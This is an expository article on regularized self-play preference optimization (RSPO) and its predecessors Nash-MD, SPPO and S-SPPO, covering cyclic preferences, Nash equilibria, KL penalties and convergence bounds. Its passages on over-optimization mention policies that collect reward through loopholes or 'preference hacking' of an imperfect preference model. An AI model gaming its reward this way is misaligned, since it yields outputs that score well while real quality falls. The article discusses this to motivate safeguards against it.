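# Regularized self-play preference optimization (RSPO) for aligning language models

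## Why cyclic preferences lead to a game

Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization (RSPO) fine-tunes language models so that people prefer their responses. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a game between two copies of a model, each trying to give the preferred response, with a penalty that keeps the model close to a trusted starting point. The main reason to use a game is that a group's preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no ranking of responses from best to worst agrees with them.

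### Learning from comparisons

This kind of fine-tuning uses comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the one they like more. Researchers turned to such comparisons because a good objective is hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that collected high rewards through loopholes while missing the intended task. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

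Some notation helps from here on. A policy, written π, is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A preference model is a function that gives P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y'. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a single score r(y) and that

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))).

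The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, as in chess ratings. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of log 2 gives two thirds.

Under this assumption, most people prefer y to y' exactly when r(y) > r(y'). Suppose that a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The scores would then have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Changing the formula does not help, because the contradiction arises whenever each response has a single score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle.

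### A population with a cycle

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what a reward model does when preferences are cyclic. The example has three responses and three groups of people. Group 1 always prefers y2 to y1, group 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and group 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Each group splits evenly on the other two comparisons. Group 1 is 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two are 1/3 + ε/2 each, so ε measures how far the groups are from equal size.

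| Comparison | Probability | Equal groups (ε = 0) | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y2 over y1 | 2/3 − ε/2 | 0.667 | 0.617 |
| y1 over y3 | 2/3 + ε/4 | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| y3 over y2 | 2/3 + ε/4 | 0.667 | 0.692 |

Both columns of numbers contain a cycle. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the training comparisons. With ε = 0.1 and all pairs equally common, y1 wins 53.75% of its comparisons with the other two, y3 wins 50% and y2 wins 46.25%. So y1 gets the highest score by a small margin, and a policy that maximizes the reward outputs y1 every time. Yet y2, the response with the lowest score, wins 61.7% of its comparisons with y1. If ε falls just below zero, the reward-maximizing policy switches from always outputting y1 to always outputting y2.

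Munos and colleagues propose a mixture instead. With equal groups, it gives each response probability 1/3, and with ε = 0.1, the probabilities are about (0.383, 0.383, 0.233). The mixture changes smoothly as the group sizes change. Munos and colleagues consider it better aligned with a diverse population, which seems fair, though each user gets a random draw from the mixture rather than their own group's favorite.

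No group in this example has a cycle of strict preferences, and the cycle appears only when the groups are combined. The groups may still seem odd, since group 1 ranks y2 above y1 but is indifferent between y3 and either of them, which no set of scores can produce. A second example from Munos and colleagues avoids this by using three people who each have a complete ranking. The first ranks y3 above y1 above y2, the second y2 above y3 above y1, and the third y1 above y2 above y3. Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. This cycle, which runs in the opposite direction from the first, is an example of the Condorcet paradox from voting theory.

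### The game and what its solution guarantees

If no response is best, one can still ask for a policy that no other policy beats. Write P(π ≻ π') for the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π'. The objective is

π* = arg max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

One player picks a policy π and receives P(π ≻ π'), while the other picks π' and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The payoffs always add up to one and the players have the same options, so neither can secure more than half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each can secure exactly half. A policy that does so is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching away from it while the opponent keeps it.

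In the equilibrium for a cycle of three responses, each response gets a weight proportional to the margin in the comparison between the *other two*. With ε = 0.1, the margins above one half are 0.117 for y2 over y1 and 0.192 for each of the other comparisons, 0.5 in total. So y3 gets 0.117/0.5, or 0.233, and the other two get 0.383 each. Every response wins exactly half the time against this mixture, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no opponent can do better.

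Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, point out that the equilibrium is the same as the maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Machine-learning researchers also call it the von Neumann winner.

In social choice theory, a response that beats every other in pairwise majority comparisons is called the Condorcet winner. If one exists, the equilibrium policy always outputs it, because a policy that puts any weight elsewhere wins less than half the time against it and so cannot be an equilibrium. The Smith set extends this idea to cases with no Condorcet winner. It is the smallest set of responses whose members all beat everything outside the set. If there are no exact ties, the equilibrium puts all its weight inside the Smith set, a property called Smith consistency. In the three-group example, the Smith set contains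 all three responses. If a fourth response lost to each of them, the equilibrium would give it no weight.

Training uses a learned preference model, so it matters how much model error these properties can tolerate. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the payoff P with a function of P and study which functions preserve each property. The equilibrium still selects the Condorcet winner as long as the learned model puts each majority on the correct side of one half, even if it badly misjudges the size of the majority. Smith consistency also requires the model's probabilities for "y over y'" and "y' over y" to add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models used in practice do not guarantee this.

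The equilibrium does not represent people in proportion to their numbers. Suppose there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer y1 to y2. Then y1 is the Condorcet winner and the policy never outputs y2, even though 49% of people prefer it. A policy with preference matching would output y1 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that, under conditions that look reasonable for language models, no payoff makes such a target policy the unique equilibrium in every case. The conditions are that the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, and that neither this function nor the payoff for a tie depends on the number of possible responses. A payoff that depends on this number can succeed, but for text the number is enormous and unknown.

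Cai and Zheng find the same weakness in a setting where the model draws k responses and the user keeps the favorite. The best win rate that any method can guarantee in general against an opponent with a single response is k/(k+1), or 80% with four draws. Sampling repeatedly from the equilibrium of the two-player game can fall far short of that. In the 51-to-49 case, all k draws are the same response, so the win rate against an opponent who always outputs y2 stays at 51% however large k becomes. To fix this, they propose a game with k + 1 players, in which each policy competes against the other k together. RSPO keeps the two-player game, so these limits apply to it.

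### Do preferences really cycle?

Cyclic preferences are possible but not necessarily common. Munos and colleagues cite 1969 work by Amos Tversky on whether individual people have them, and treat the question as unsettled. For groups, the Condorcet paradox shows that three voters are enough to produce a cycle, but the voters are invented, so the example doesn't show how often cycles occur in practice.

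In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three language models compare long answers to the same questions and counted how often three judgments formed a cycle. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. RSPO, like most methods of its kind, trains against a model's judgments rather than fresh human ones, so these cycles can affect its training. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer cycles from GPT-4o than from Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker judge, and treats consistency as generally a sign of a more capable judge. On that view, many of the cycles are mistakes, which weakens the case for using a game to account for them.

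A different explanation fits the Condorcet story better. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model's choices can mix several orderings, each coherent on its own, and pooling them produces the cycles. If so, the cycles carry information about competing preferences and are worth keeping. Both explanations can be true, for different judgments, and the rates alone do not show which one applies to a given judgment.

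A game can also be justified when preferences contain no cycles. Munos and colleagues construct an example in which preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2 for y1, y2 and y3, but the policy must give y1 twice the probability of y2. The policy with the highest expected reward chooses y1 two thirds of the time and y2 one third, for an average of 0.73, against 0.69 for always choosing y3. But people prefer y3 to a draw from that mixture with probability 50/99, just over half, because a rare excellent response raises the average score more than it raises the chance of winning. The example is relevant because a penalty that ties a policy to its starting point acts as a soft version of such a constraint.

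### The reference policy and the two directions of KL

The other half of RSPO is that penalty, which keeps the policy near a reference policy, μ, typically a model that developers have already trained on good examples. Developers may know μ to be safe, and the preference model tends to be most accurate on the kind of response that μ produces. Far from μ, the preference model is unreliable, and training will push the policy toward responses that it overrates. This leads to over-optimization, where the policy's score from an imperfect preference model keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. The risk is a particular concern for Tang and colleagues because PairRM, the preference model in most of their experiments, has only 0.4 billion parameters and evaluates policies several times its size.

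To penalize distance one has to measure it, and the usual measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, gives different answers depending on which policy comes first:

- Reverse KL: KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))
- Forward KL: KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ(y) log(μ(y)/π(y))

Both sums run over all responses and are zero only when the two policies are identical. Reverse KL weights each response by how often the *new* policy produces it, while forward KL weights it by how often the *reference* policy does.

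For example, a reference policy with two peaks might give responses a and c probability 0.495 each, and an awkward compromise b only 0.01. The table compares three policies with this reference policy.

| Policy (a, b, c) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01): c becomes rare | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| (0.9899, 0.01, 0.0001): c almost disappears | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3): everything equally likely | 0.91 | 0.36 |

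Cutting c from one response in a hundred to one in ten thousand barely changes reverse KL, because a policy that hardly ever outputs c gives that term almost no weight. The total stays below 0.69 however rare c becomes. Forward KL keeps the weight at 0.495 while the logarithm grows without limit, so its penalty for dropping a peak is unbounded. For the flat policy, reverse KL is the larger of the two. The policy covers both peaks, which keeps forward KL low, but it outputs the compromise b a third of the time, which reverse KL penalizes heavily. Tang and colleagues accordingly call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-averaging. The penalty on b is the useful part for limiting over-optimization, because the preference model is least reliable on responses that μ almost never gives.

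Although reverse KL tolerates a lost peak, it does not cause one, because it is still smallest when π equals μ. In the game, it works against the collapse onto the majority's response. For the population that splits 51 to 49, suppose that μ outputs the two responses equally often and that each player incurs a reverse KL penalty of strength τ = 0.1. At equilibrium, the log-odds of y1 over y2 equal the difference in their win probabilities divided by τ, here 0.01/0.1, so the policy outputs y1 about 52.5% of the time instead of always. With a 90-to-10 split, the same penalty gives 98.2%. The policy still outputs the minority's response in both cases, but how often depends on τ and μ as well as on how many people want it.

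## Two earlier methods: Nash-MD and SPPO

When there are only two possible responses, a short formula gives the regularized equilibrium. A language model can produce far too many responses for that formula to be practical, so training has to approach the equilibrium in steps. RSPO builds on two iterative methods, Nash-MD and SPPO. Nash-MD penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and its final policy is proven to converge, but it needs an opponent that is awkward to sample from. SPPO has no such penalty and is easier to run, but its convergence theorem covers only the average of the policies produced during training.

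### Nash-MD: playing against a mixture

Munos and colleagues build the penalty into the payoff of the game:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π'‖μ).

Each player's penalty for distance from μ is subtracted from its own payoff and added to the opponent's, so the two payoffs still add up to one. The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Without it there can be many equilibria. For example, if all responses tie, every policy is an equilibrium.

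The usual way to approach such an equilibrium is mirror descent. In each round, the policy shifts toward responses that do well against its opponent, and a KL term keeps the shift small. Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent) changes the opponent. In round t it combines the current policy πₜ with the reference policy into a geometric mixture mₜ:

mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

Here η is the learning rate, and ∝ means that one still has to divide by the sum over all responses to get probabilities. Up to that division, the log-probability of each response is a weighted average of its log-probabilities under the two policies. The new policy is

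πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ mₜ)),

where P(y ≻ mₜ) is the probability that a person prefers y to a response drawn from the mixture. So each round pulls the policy toward μ and then raises the responses that beat the result.

Write q for the regularized equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that in every round

KL(q‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(q‖πₜ) + 2η².

The factor 1 − ητ comes from mixing in the reference policy. The other half of the round could in principle undo that progress, but it contributes at most η(1/2 − P_τ(q ≻ mₜ)) plus the final 2η². The first of these is never positive, because the equilibrium scores at least one half against every opponent, and 2η² is the cost of taking steps of finite size. With a constant η the bound levels off at 2η/τ. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the learning rate over time, setting it to 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, and obtain

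KL(q‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This is last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. This is useful for language models because there is no need to store earlier versions or sample from them. The bound also does not depend on the smallest probability μ gives to any response, which is tiny for long texts. An analysis of ordinary mirror descent by Shani and colleagues, which Munos and colleagues cite, also gives last-iterate convergence, but at a speed that depends on this probability.

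The bound is loose when the penalty is weak. With τ = 0.1 it equals 800/(T + 1), so it takes about 800 rounds to fall to 1. A larger τ makes the bound fall faster, but the policy then converges to an equilibrium closer to μ.

### The summarization experiment

The theorem assumes that one can list every response, compute its win probability exactly and solve each round's update exactly. For language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximation called Nash-MD-PG (for policy gradient). It draws a response y from the current policy and y' from the mixture, and then takes one gradient step in the direction

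∇ log π(y) · (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))).

Sampling y' is difficult because normalizing the mixture requires a sum over all possible texts. Nash-MD-PG instead mixes the two models one token at a time, averaging their scores for the next token. This produces a different distribution over whole responses, and Munos and colleagues leave studying the difference to future work. They also choose the reference policy's share of the mixture separately, although the theorem fixes it at ητ. The convergence proof therefore does not cover the version they ran.

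The Nash-MD experiments trained models to summarize Reddit posts. A preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 92,820 examples, supplied the win probabilities, and each policy trained for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, then compared summaries from each pair of policies 2,000 times, for a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The RLHF baseline in the table used a reward model of the same size as the preference model.

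| Reference policy's share of the opponent | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (best response to the starting model) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Training worked best when the opponent included a small share of the reference policy. The variant with a share of 0.125 also beat pure self-play in 59.2% of direct comparisons. Training against the reference policy alone gave the worst results, even when evaluated against that policy. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy overfits to the preference model and to that single opponent.

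There are several reasons to be cautious about the 59.8%. Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment is not meant to show that any method is superior. RLHF used a reward model and the game methods used a preference model, so the quality of those two models affects the comparison. All the game methods also shared one set of training settings. The drop from 59.8% to 51.9% between neighboring shares is too large to come from sampling error in the judging, so either the method is very sensitive to this setting or training runs vary a good deal. Finally, pure self-play leads RLHF by 0.741 to 0.259 on the regularized payoff it was trained on, but PaLM 2 slightly prefers RLHF. The KL penalty may explain part of that gap, because it enters the payoff but not PaLM 2's judgment.

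### SPPO: from multiplicative weights to a squared loss

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) avoids the mixture altogether. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from the multiplicative weights update, a standard algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analyzed for games in 1999:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)) / Z.

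The normalizer Z is the sum of πₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)) over all responses y. This update is the same as Nash-MD's with τ = 0, where the mixture reduces to the current policy and μ remains only as the starting point.

Taking logarithms gives

log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Z.

The left side measures how much more likely the response becomes, and the right side is a target that one can estimate by comparing y with other samples, apart from log Z. Wu and colleagues replace log Z with η/2 and train the new policy π to minimize the average, over responses y drawn from πₜ, of

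[log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η(P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2)]².

A response should become more likely if it beats the current policy more than half the time, and less likely if it loses more than half the time.

Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another also removes log Z. The resulting losses resemble direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Wu and colleagues object that such a loss controls only the gap between the two responses. The gap can widen because the worse response becomes less likely while the better one hardly changes. SPPO's loss instead gives each response its own target.

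The accuracy of η/2 as a replacement for log Z depends on the preferences and on η. If every comparison between two responses is an independent coin flip, each response in a large sample wins about half its comparisons, and log Z approaches η/2. If the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, log Z approaches log((exp(η) − 1)/η). For η = 1 that is 0.54, close to one half. For η = 1000, the value in Wu and colleagues' experiments, it is about 993, nearly twice η/2. The correct target for the best response would then be about 7, but SPPO's loss sets it at 500. Since no probability can exceed one, the policy can reach that target only if the response's initial probability was below exp(−500).

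Wu and colleagues defend the constant as a baseline, a number that reduces noise in the gradient and need not be exact. This works when training is on-policy, because an error in the constant then cancels out of the expected gradient. But SPPO draws its samples once per round, so the cancellation is exact only at the first step of each round. Wu and colleagues list the approximation among SPPO's limitations and suggest tuning the constant.

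### Why a guarantee for the average is not enough

SPPO's convergence theorem concerns the average policy π̄, which picks one of the policies from rounds 1 to T at random and draws a response from it. The theorem assumes that each round carries out the multiplicative weights update exactly, with the true log Z. The proof uses an inequality from Freund and Schapire, which holds for every opponent π:

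P(π̄ ≻ π) ≥ (1 − exp(−η))/(2η) − KL(π‖π₁)/(ηT).

For small η, the first term on the right is about 1/2 − η/4. Lowering η brings this term closer to one half but makes the second term larger, and setting η proportional to 1/√T balances these effects. The average policy then wins at least half the time against any opponent, up to an error of order 1/√T. With η = 1000, the first term is 0.0005, so the lower bound on the win rate is at most 0.05%, which is too low to be useful.

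Even when η is small, the last policy can also move away from the equilibrium while the average policy approaches it. This is a problem because developers deploy the last policy. Using the average would mean keeping every version of the model. The three-group example shows the last policy moving away when the groups are equal in size. Every majority is then 2/3, and the equilibrium u gives each response probability 1/3. The table shows one exact update with η = 3.

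| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Probability of beating the current policy | 0.483 | 0.550 | 0.467 |
| Policy after one update | 0.473 | 0.347 | 0.180 |

The response y3 was already too rare, and it becomes rarer because it usually loses to y1, which is still the most common response. KL(u‖π) rises from 0.0702 to 0.0754.

This is no accident of the starting point. From the update rule, the change in KL(u‖π) over one round is log Z minus η times the average of P(y ≻ πₜ) over the three responses. That average is P(u ≻ πₜ), which is exactly 1/2 because every policy ties with u in this game. So the change is

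KL(u‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(u‖πₜ) = log Z − η/2.

Z is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)) over responses y drawn from πₜ. Over the same responses, P(y ≻ πₜ) averages 1/2, because a policy's win rate against itself is 1/2. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so Z ≥ exp(η/2) and the change is never negative. If πₜ gives every response nonzero probability, the change is zero only when πₜ = u. The last policy therefore never gets closer to the equilibrium, whatever the learning rate.

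SPPO replaces log Z with η/2, and the error in this replacement is also exactly log Z − η/2. The replacement does not fix the problem. Probabilities that met all of SPPO's targets would add up to more than one, so the policy that minimizes the loss has to fall short of every target. The same calculation then shows that KL(u‖π) rises.

Over many rounds, the policy spirals outward. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) uses the same KL measure to show that strategies tend to the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. With a large learning rate, the policy gets there immediately. With η = 1000 and the same starting policy, exact updates would give a policy that almost always outputs y2 after the first round and y3 after the second and third. An opponent that always outputs y1 would beat that final policy two thirds of the time.

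Another possible remedy, besides a penalty, is an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which also uses the previous round's payoffs to anticipate the opponent's next move. In *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), Daskalakis and Panageas prove that its KL divergence from the equilibrium falls by at least an amount of order η³ per round until the policy is near a stationary point. But this version has no pull toward a reference policy, so it would not help with an unreliable preference model.

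### SPPO in practice

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it for three rounds on about 20,000 prompts each. For every prompt, the current policy generated five responses, and the small preference model PairRM compared them in pairs. They used each response's average result to estimate P(y ≻ πₜ). They trained on only the best and worst of the five, with a batch size of 64 and η = 1000. This again departs from the theory, because the loss assumes responses sampled from πₜ without selection.

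The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Such judges favor long answers, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for that. Wu and colleagues also trained the same model with repeated rounds of DPO and IPO, a related method that fits the gap between two responses with a squared loss.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 (characters) |
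|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |

SPPO was the only one of the three that kept improving. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, its score rose from 22.9% to 38.8%. The gains were less steady on other benchmarks, such as MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, where Mistral's average fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after one round and ended at 7.59.

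It is less clear how much of this comes from the game. When Wu and colleagues estimated the win rates from only the best and worst of the five responses, the final result was almost the same, at 28.3%. Precise win rates against the current policy therefore seem to matter little, although they are exact targets in the theory.

The results also call for caution about the preference model, PairRM, which ranks IPO's final policy above SPPO's even though IPO's length-controlled win rate had been falling since the first round. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias toward longer responses. They argue that SPPO itself did not over-optimize, because using PairRM to pick the best of 16 samples still raised its final score to 32.1%. This shows that PairRM could still be used to distinguish good responses from bad ones after three rounds. Longer training may still lead to over-optimization,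 because, as Tang and colleagues point out, SPPO's policy can drift far from μ over multiple rounds.

### S-SPPO: correcting an overconfident judge

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, trace part of SPPO's instability to the win rates it trains on. They found that PairRM often gives extreme probabilities to pairs of responses that mean nearly the same thing. SPPO multiplies these probabilities by 1000 and uses them as training targets, so the policy learns to separate responses that hardly differ.

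Their method, S-SPPO, makes two changes. It uses a small text-embedding model to measure the similarity S between the best and worst response, from 0 to 1, and pulls both estimated win rates toward one half:

adjusted win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S)(estimated win rate − 1/2).

If PairRM gives the better response a win rate of 0.9 and the similarity is also 0.9, the adjusted rate is 0.54, and the target in the loss falls from 400 to 40. The other change penalizes similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Chen and colleagues add this penalty because training often on adjusted rates near one half could leave the model unable to tell responses apart.

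On AlpacaEval 2.0, S-SPPO raised the final length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 30.8% for Mistral and from 38.8% to 41.0% for Llama, with somewhat longer responses from both. In a separate evaluation with a newer judge configuration, Llama scored 44.8% with SPPO, 46.2% with only the adjusted win rates, 45.2% with only the new penalty and 47.5% with both. The gains are modest but consistent. The evidence that SPPO was unstable is weaker. Chen and colleagues describe a "severe performance collapse" on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, where SPPO's score with Llama fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over three rounds. That drop is smaller than the standard error of a score near 30% on 500 prompts, which is about two points.

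With S-SPPO, the last policy can still move away from the equilibrium. This happens in the equal-groups cycle if all pairs are equally similar, because the adjustment then has the same effect as a smaller η. Chen and colleagues do carry over SPPO's guarantee for the average policy, using the fact that similarity is the same in both directions, so the adjusted probabilities for "y over y'" and "y' over y" still add up to one. Neither change ties the policy to μ. The adjustment makes PairRM's judgments less extreme when two responses are alike, but it does not change them when the responses are different, even if PairRM is wrong about which is better.

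## How RSPO works and when it converges

RSPO keeps SPPO's training procedure and adds a penalty that pulls the policy toward μ in every round. Tang, Yoon and colleagues introduced the method in *Game-Theoretic Regularized Self-Play Alignment of Large Language Models*, presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025 with results for one base model. The full paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 and adds results for two more base models.

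### The loss and one round of training

The loss is SPPO's squared error plus the penalty:

L(π) = average over y from πₜ of [log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η(P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2)]² + λR(π, μ).

With λ = 0 this is SPPO. The general version also lets developers replace P(y ≻ πₜ) with another training signal, such as the probability of beating a different opponent. A round of training has three steps:

1. As in SPPO, the current policy πₜ writes five responses to each prompt, and PairRM's comparisons among them give the estimates of P(y ≻ πₜ). In the first round πₜ is μ itself.
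2. The training code estimates the penalty, in most versions from the same five responses.
3. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and the resulting policy becomes πₜ₊₁, the opponent in the next round. The reference policy μ stays fixed.

The penalty is a divergence that can't be summed over all possible texts, so Tang and colleagues estimate it by averaging over sampled responses. They use forward KL, reverse KL, and the chi-squared divergence, ½ Σ (π(y) − μ(y))²/μ(y).

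| Penalty | Quantity to average | Source of the responses | Clipping | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (log(π(y)/μ(y)))² | current policy | none | 0.5 |
| Forward KL, importance-sampled | μ(y)/π(y) | current policy | 10 | 0.1 |
| Forward KL, direct | log(μ(y)/π(y)) | reference policy | none | 1.0 |
| Chi-squared | π(y)/μ(y) | current policy | 10 | 0.1 |

Most of these averages are poor estimates of the divergence itself. For example, the average of μ(y)/π(y) over responses from π is always exactly 1. But training uses only the gradient, and with the sampled responses held fixed, the average has the same gradient as the divergence. The exception is reverse KL, where the gradient is twice as large because the stated formula omits a factor of one half that appears in its proof. This is harmless, since developers tune λ anyway.

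The two plain ratios can become enormous for long texts, so Tang and colleagues clip the ratios' gradients at a maximum of 10. This keeps training stable but weakens the penalty where the two policies differ most. Importance-sampled forward KL can also fail to penalize the policy for dropping one of μ's peaks. The penalty is unbounded in theory, but if the policy outputs a response once in 10,000 attempts, five samples will almost never include it. The direct version avoids this by sampling from μ, which requires generating a second set of responses.

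### Nash-MD as a special case

Suppose that the opponent is Nash-MD's mixture mₜ and the penalty is reverse KL, with the estimator in the table. When training is on-policy, π equals πₜ at the moment of the update, so log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) is zero and the gradient of the loss is

−2η · average of ∇ log π(y) · (P(y ≻ mₜ) − 1/2 − (λ/η) log(π(y)/μ(y))).

A descent step along this gradient is the Nash-MD-PG step with τ = λ/η. Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a longer derivation that sets a nonzero average to zero. The direct calculation does not need that step.

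In practice, RSPO uses the current policy πₜ as the opponent instead of Nash-MD's geometric mixture. This avoids having to sample from the mixture. It also allows penalties other than reverse KL, the only penalty for which the mixture makes sense. But Nash-MD's convergence proof relied on the mixture, so RSPO needs a different proof.

### Magnetic mirror descent

The proof comes from work on games such as poker. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning ...*, study an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. In the notation used here, each round picks the policy π that maximizes

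P(π ≻ πₜ) − τ KL(π‖μ) − (1/η) KL(π‖πₜ).

The last term keeps the step small, as in ordinary mirror descent. The middle term is the "magnet", which attracts the policy to μ. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [πₜ(y) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

RSPO's loss leads to nearly the same formula. With the reverse KL estimator, the loss for a single response is a sum of two squares, [log π − log πₜ − η(P − 1/2)]² + λ[log π − log μ]². Setting its derivative to zero gives

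log π = (log πₜ + λ log μ + η(P − 1/2)) / (1 + λ),

which is the magnetic update with ητ = λ, except that the constant 1/2 again stands in for the exact normalizer.

Tang and colleagues call the version with an arbitrary penalty R generalized magnetic mirror descent. They prove its convergence by applying a theorem that Sokota and colleagues had already stated for general penalties. Writing q for the regularized equilibrium, the theorem gives

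KL(q‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1/(1+ητ))ᵗ · KL(q‖π₁).

This is last-iterate convergence at a geometric rate, with a constant learning rate. It requires that

- the game is monotone, a condition explained below;
- η is at most τ/L², where L measures how quickly win probabilities change with the opponent;
- R curves at least as strongly as negative entropy, Σ π(y) log π(y);
- the equilibrium gives every response a positive probability.

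Monotonicity means that for any two policies π and π', the sum over y of (π(y) − π'(y)) · (P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ π')) is never positive. In preference games, this sum is always zero. If we write P(y ≻ y') as 1/2 + A(y, y'), then A is antisymmetric, meaning A(y, y') = −A(y', y), because the probabilities of "y over y'" and "y' over y" add up to one. The halves cancel in the sum, and the remaining terms cancel in pairs. Tang and colleagues give a different argument that treats the opponent as fixed. It fails here because the opponent changes every round in self-play, but the antisymmetry of A can be used to fix it.

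The same decomposition gives the limit on the learning rate. L is the largest absolute value of A, which cannot exceed 1/2, so η ≤ 4τ is always enough. Tang and colleagues' condition, η ≤ τ, is stricter than necessary. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the bound on the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1.04 per round, or tenfold in 59 rounds. Nash-MD's bound shrinks tenfold only when the total number of rounds grows tenfold.

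In the equal-groups cycle, the equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3, and unregularized updates always push the policy away from it. Regularizing toward a uniform μ does not change this equilibrium. The table shows the magnet's effect by comparing one exact update at η = 3 with and without a reverse KL penalty of strength τ = 0.1.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | KL from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
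| Current policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.0702 |
| After an update without the penalty | 0.473 | 0.347 | 0.180 | 0.0754 |
| After an update with the penalty | 0.442 | 0.348 | 0.210 | 0.0455 |

With the penalty, the step moves toward the equilibrium instead of away from it. The theorem guarantees a fall to 0.0540 or below, and the actual fall is larger. The learning rate is also within the theorem's limit. All majorities in this cycle are 2/3, so L is 1/6 and η can be as large as 3.6.

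### Which penalties satisfy the curvature condition

Tang and colleagues write that forward KL is the only penalty they tested that violates the condition on R. One can check this by comparing second derivatives with respect to the probability π(y) of a single response.

| Function | Second derivative | At least as large as negative entropy's |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | 1/π | (the standard) |
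| Reverse KL | 1/π | always |
| Forward KL | μ/π² | where π ≤ μ |
| Chi-squared | 1/μ | where π ≥ μ |

Reverse KL meets the condition exactly. Forward KL falls short on responses that are more likely under the policy than under μ, as good responses should be after training. So far this agrees with the paper.

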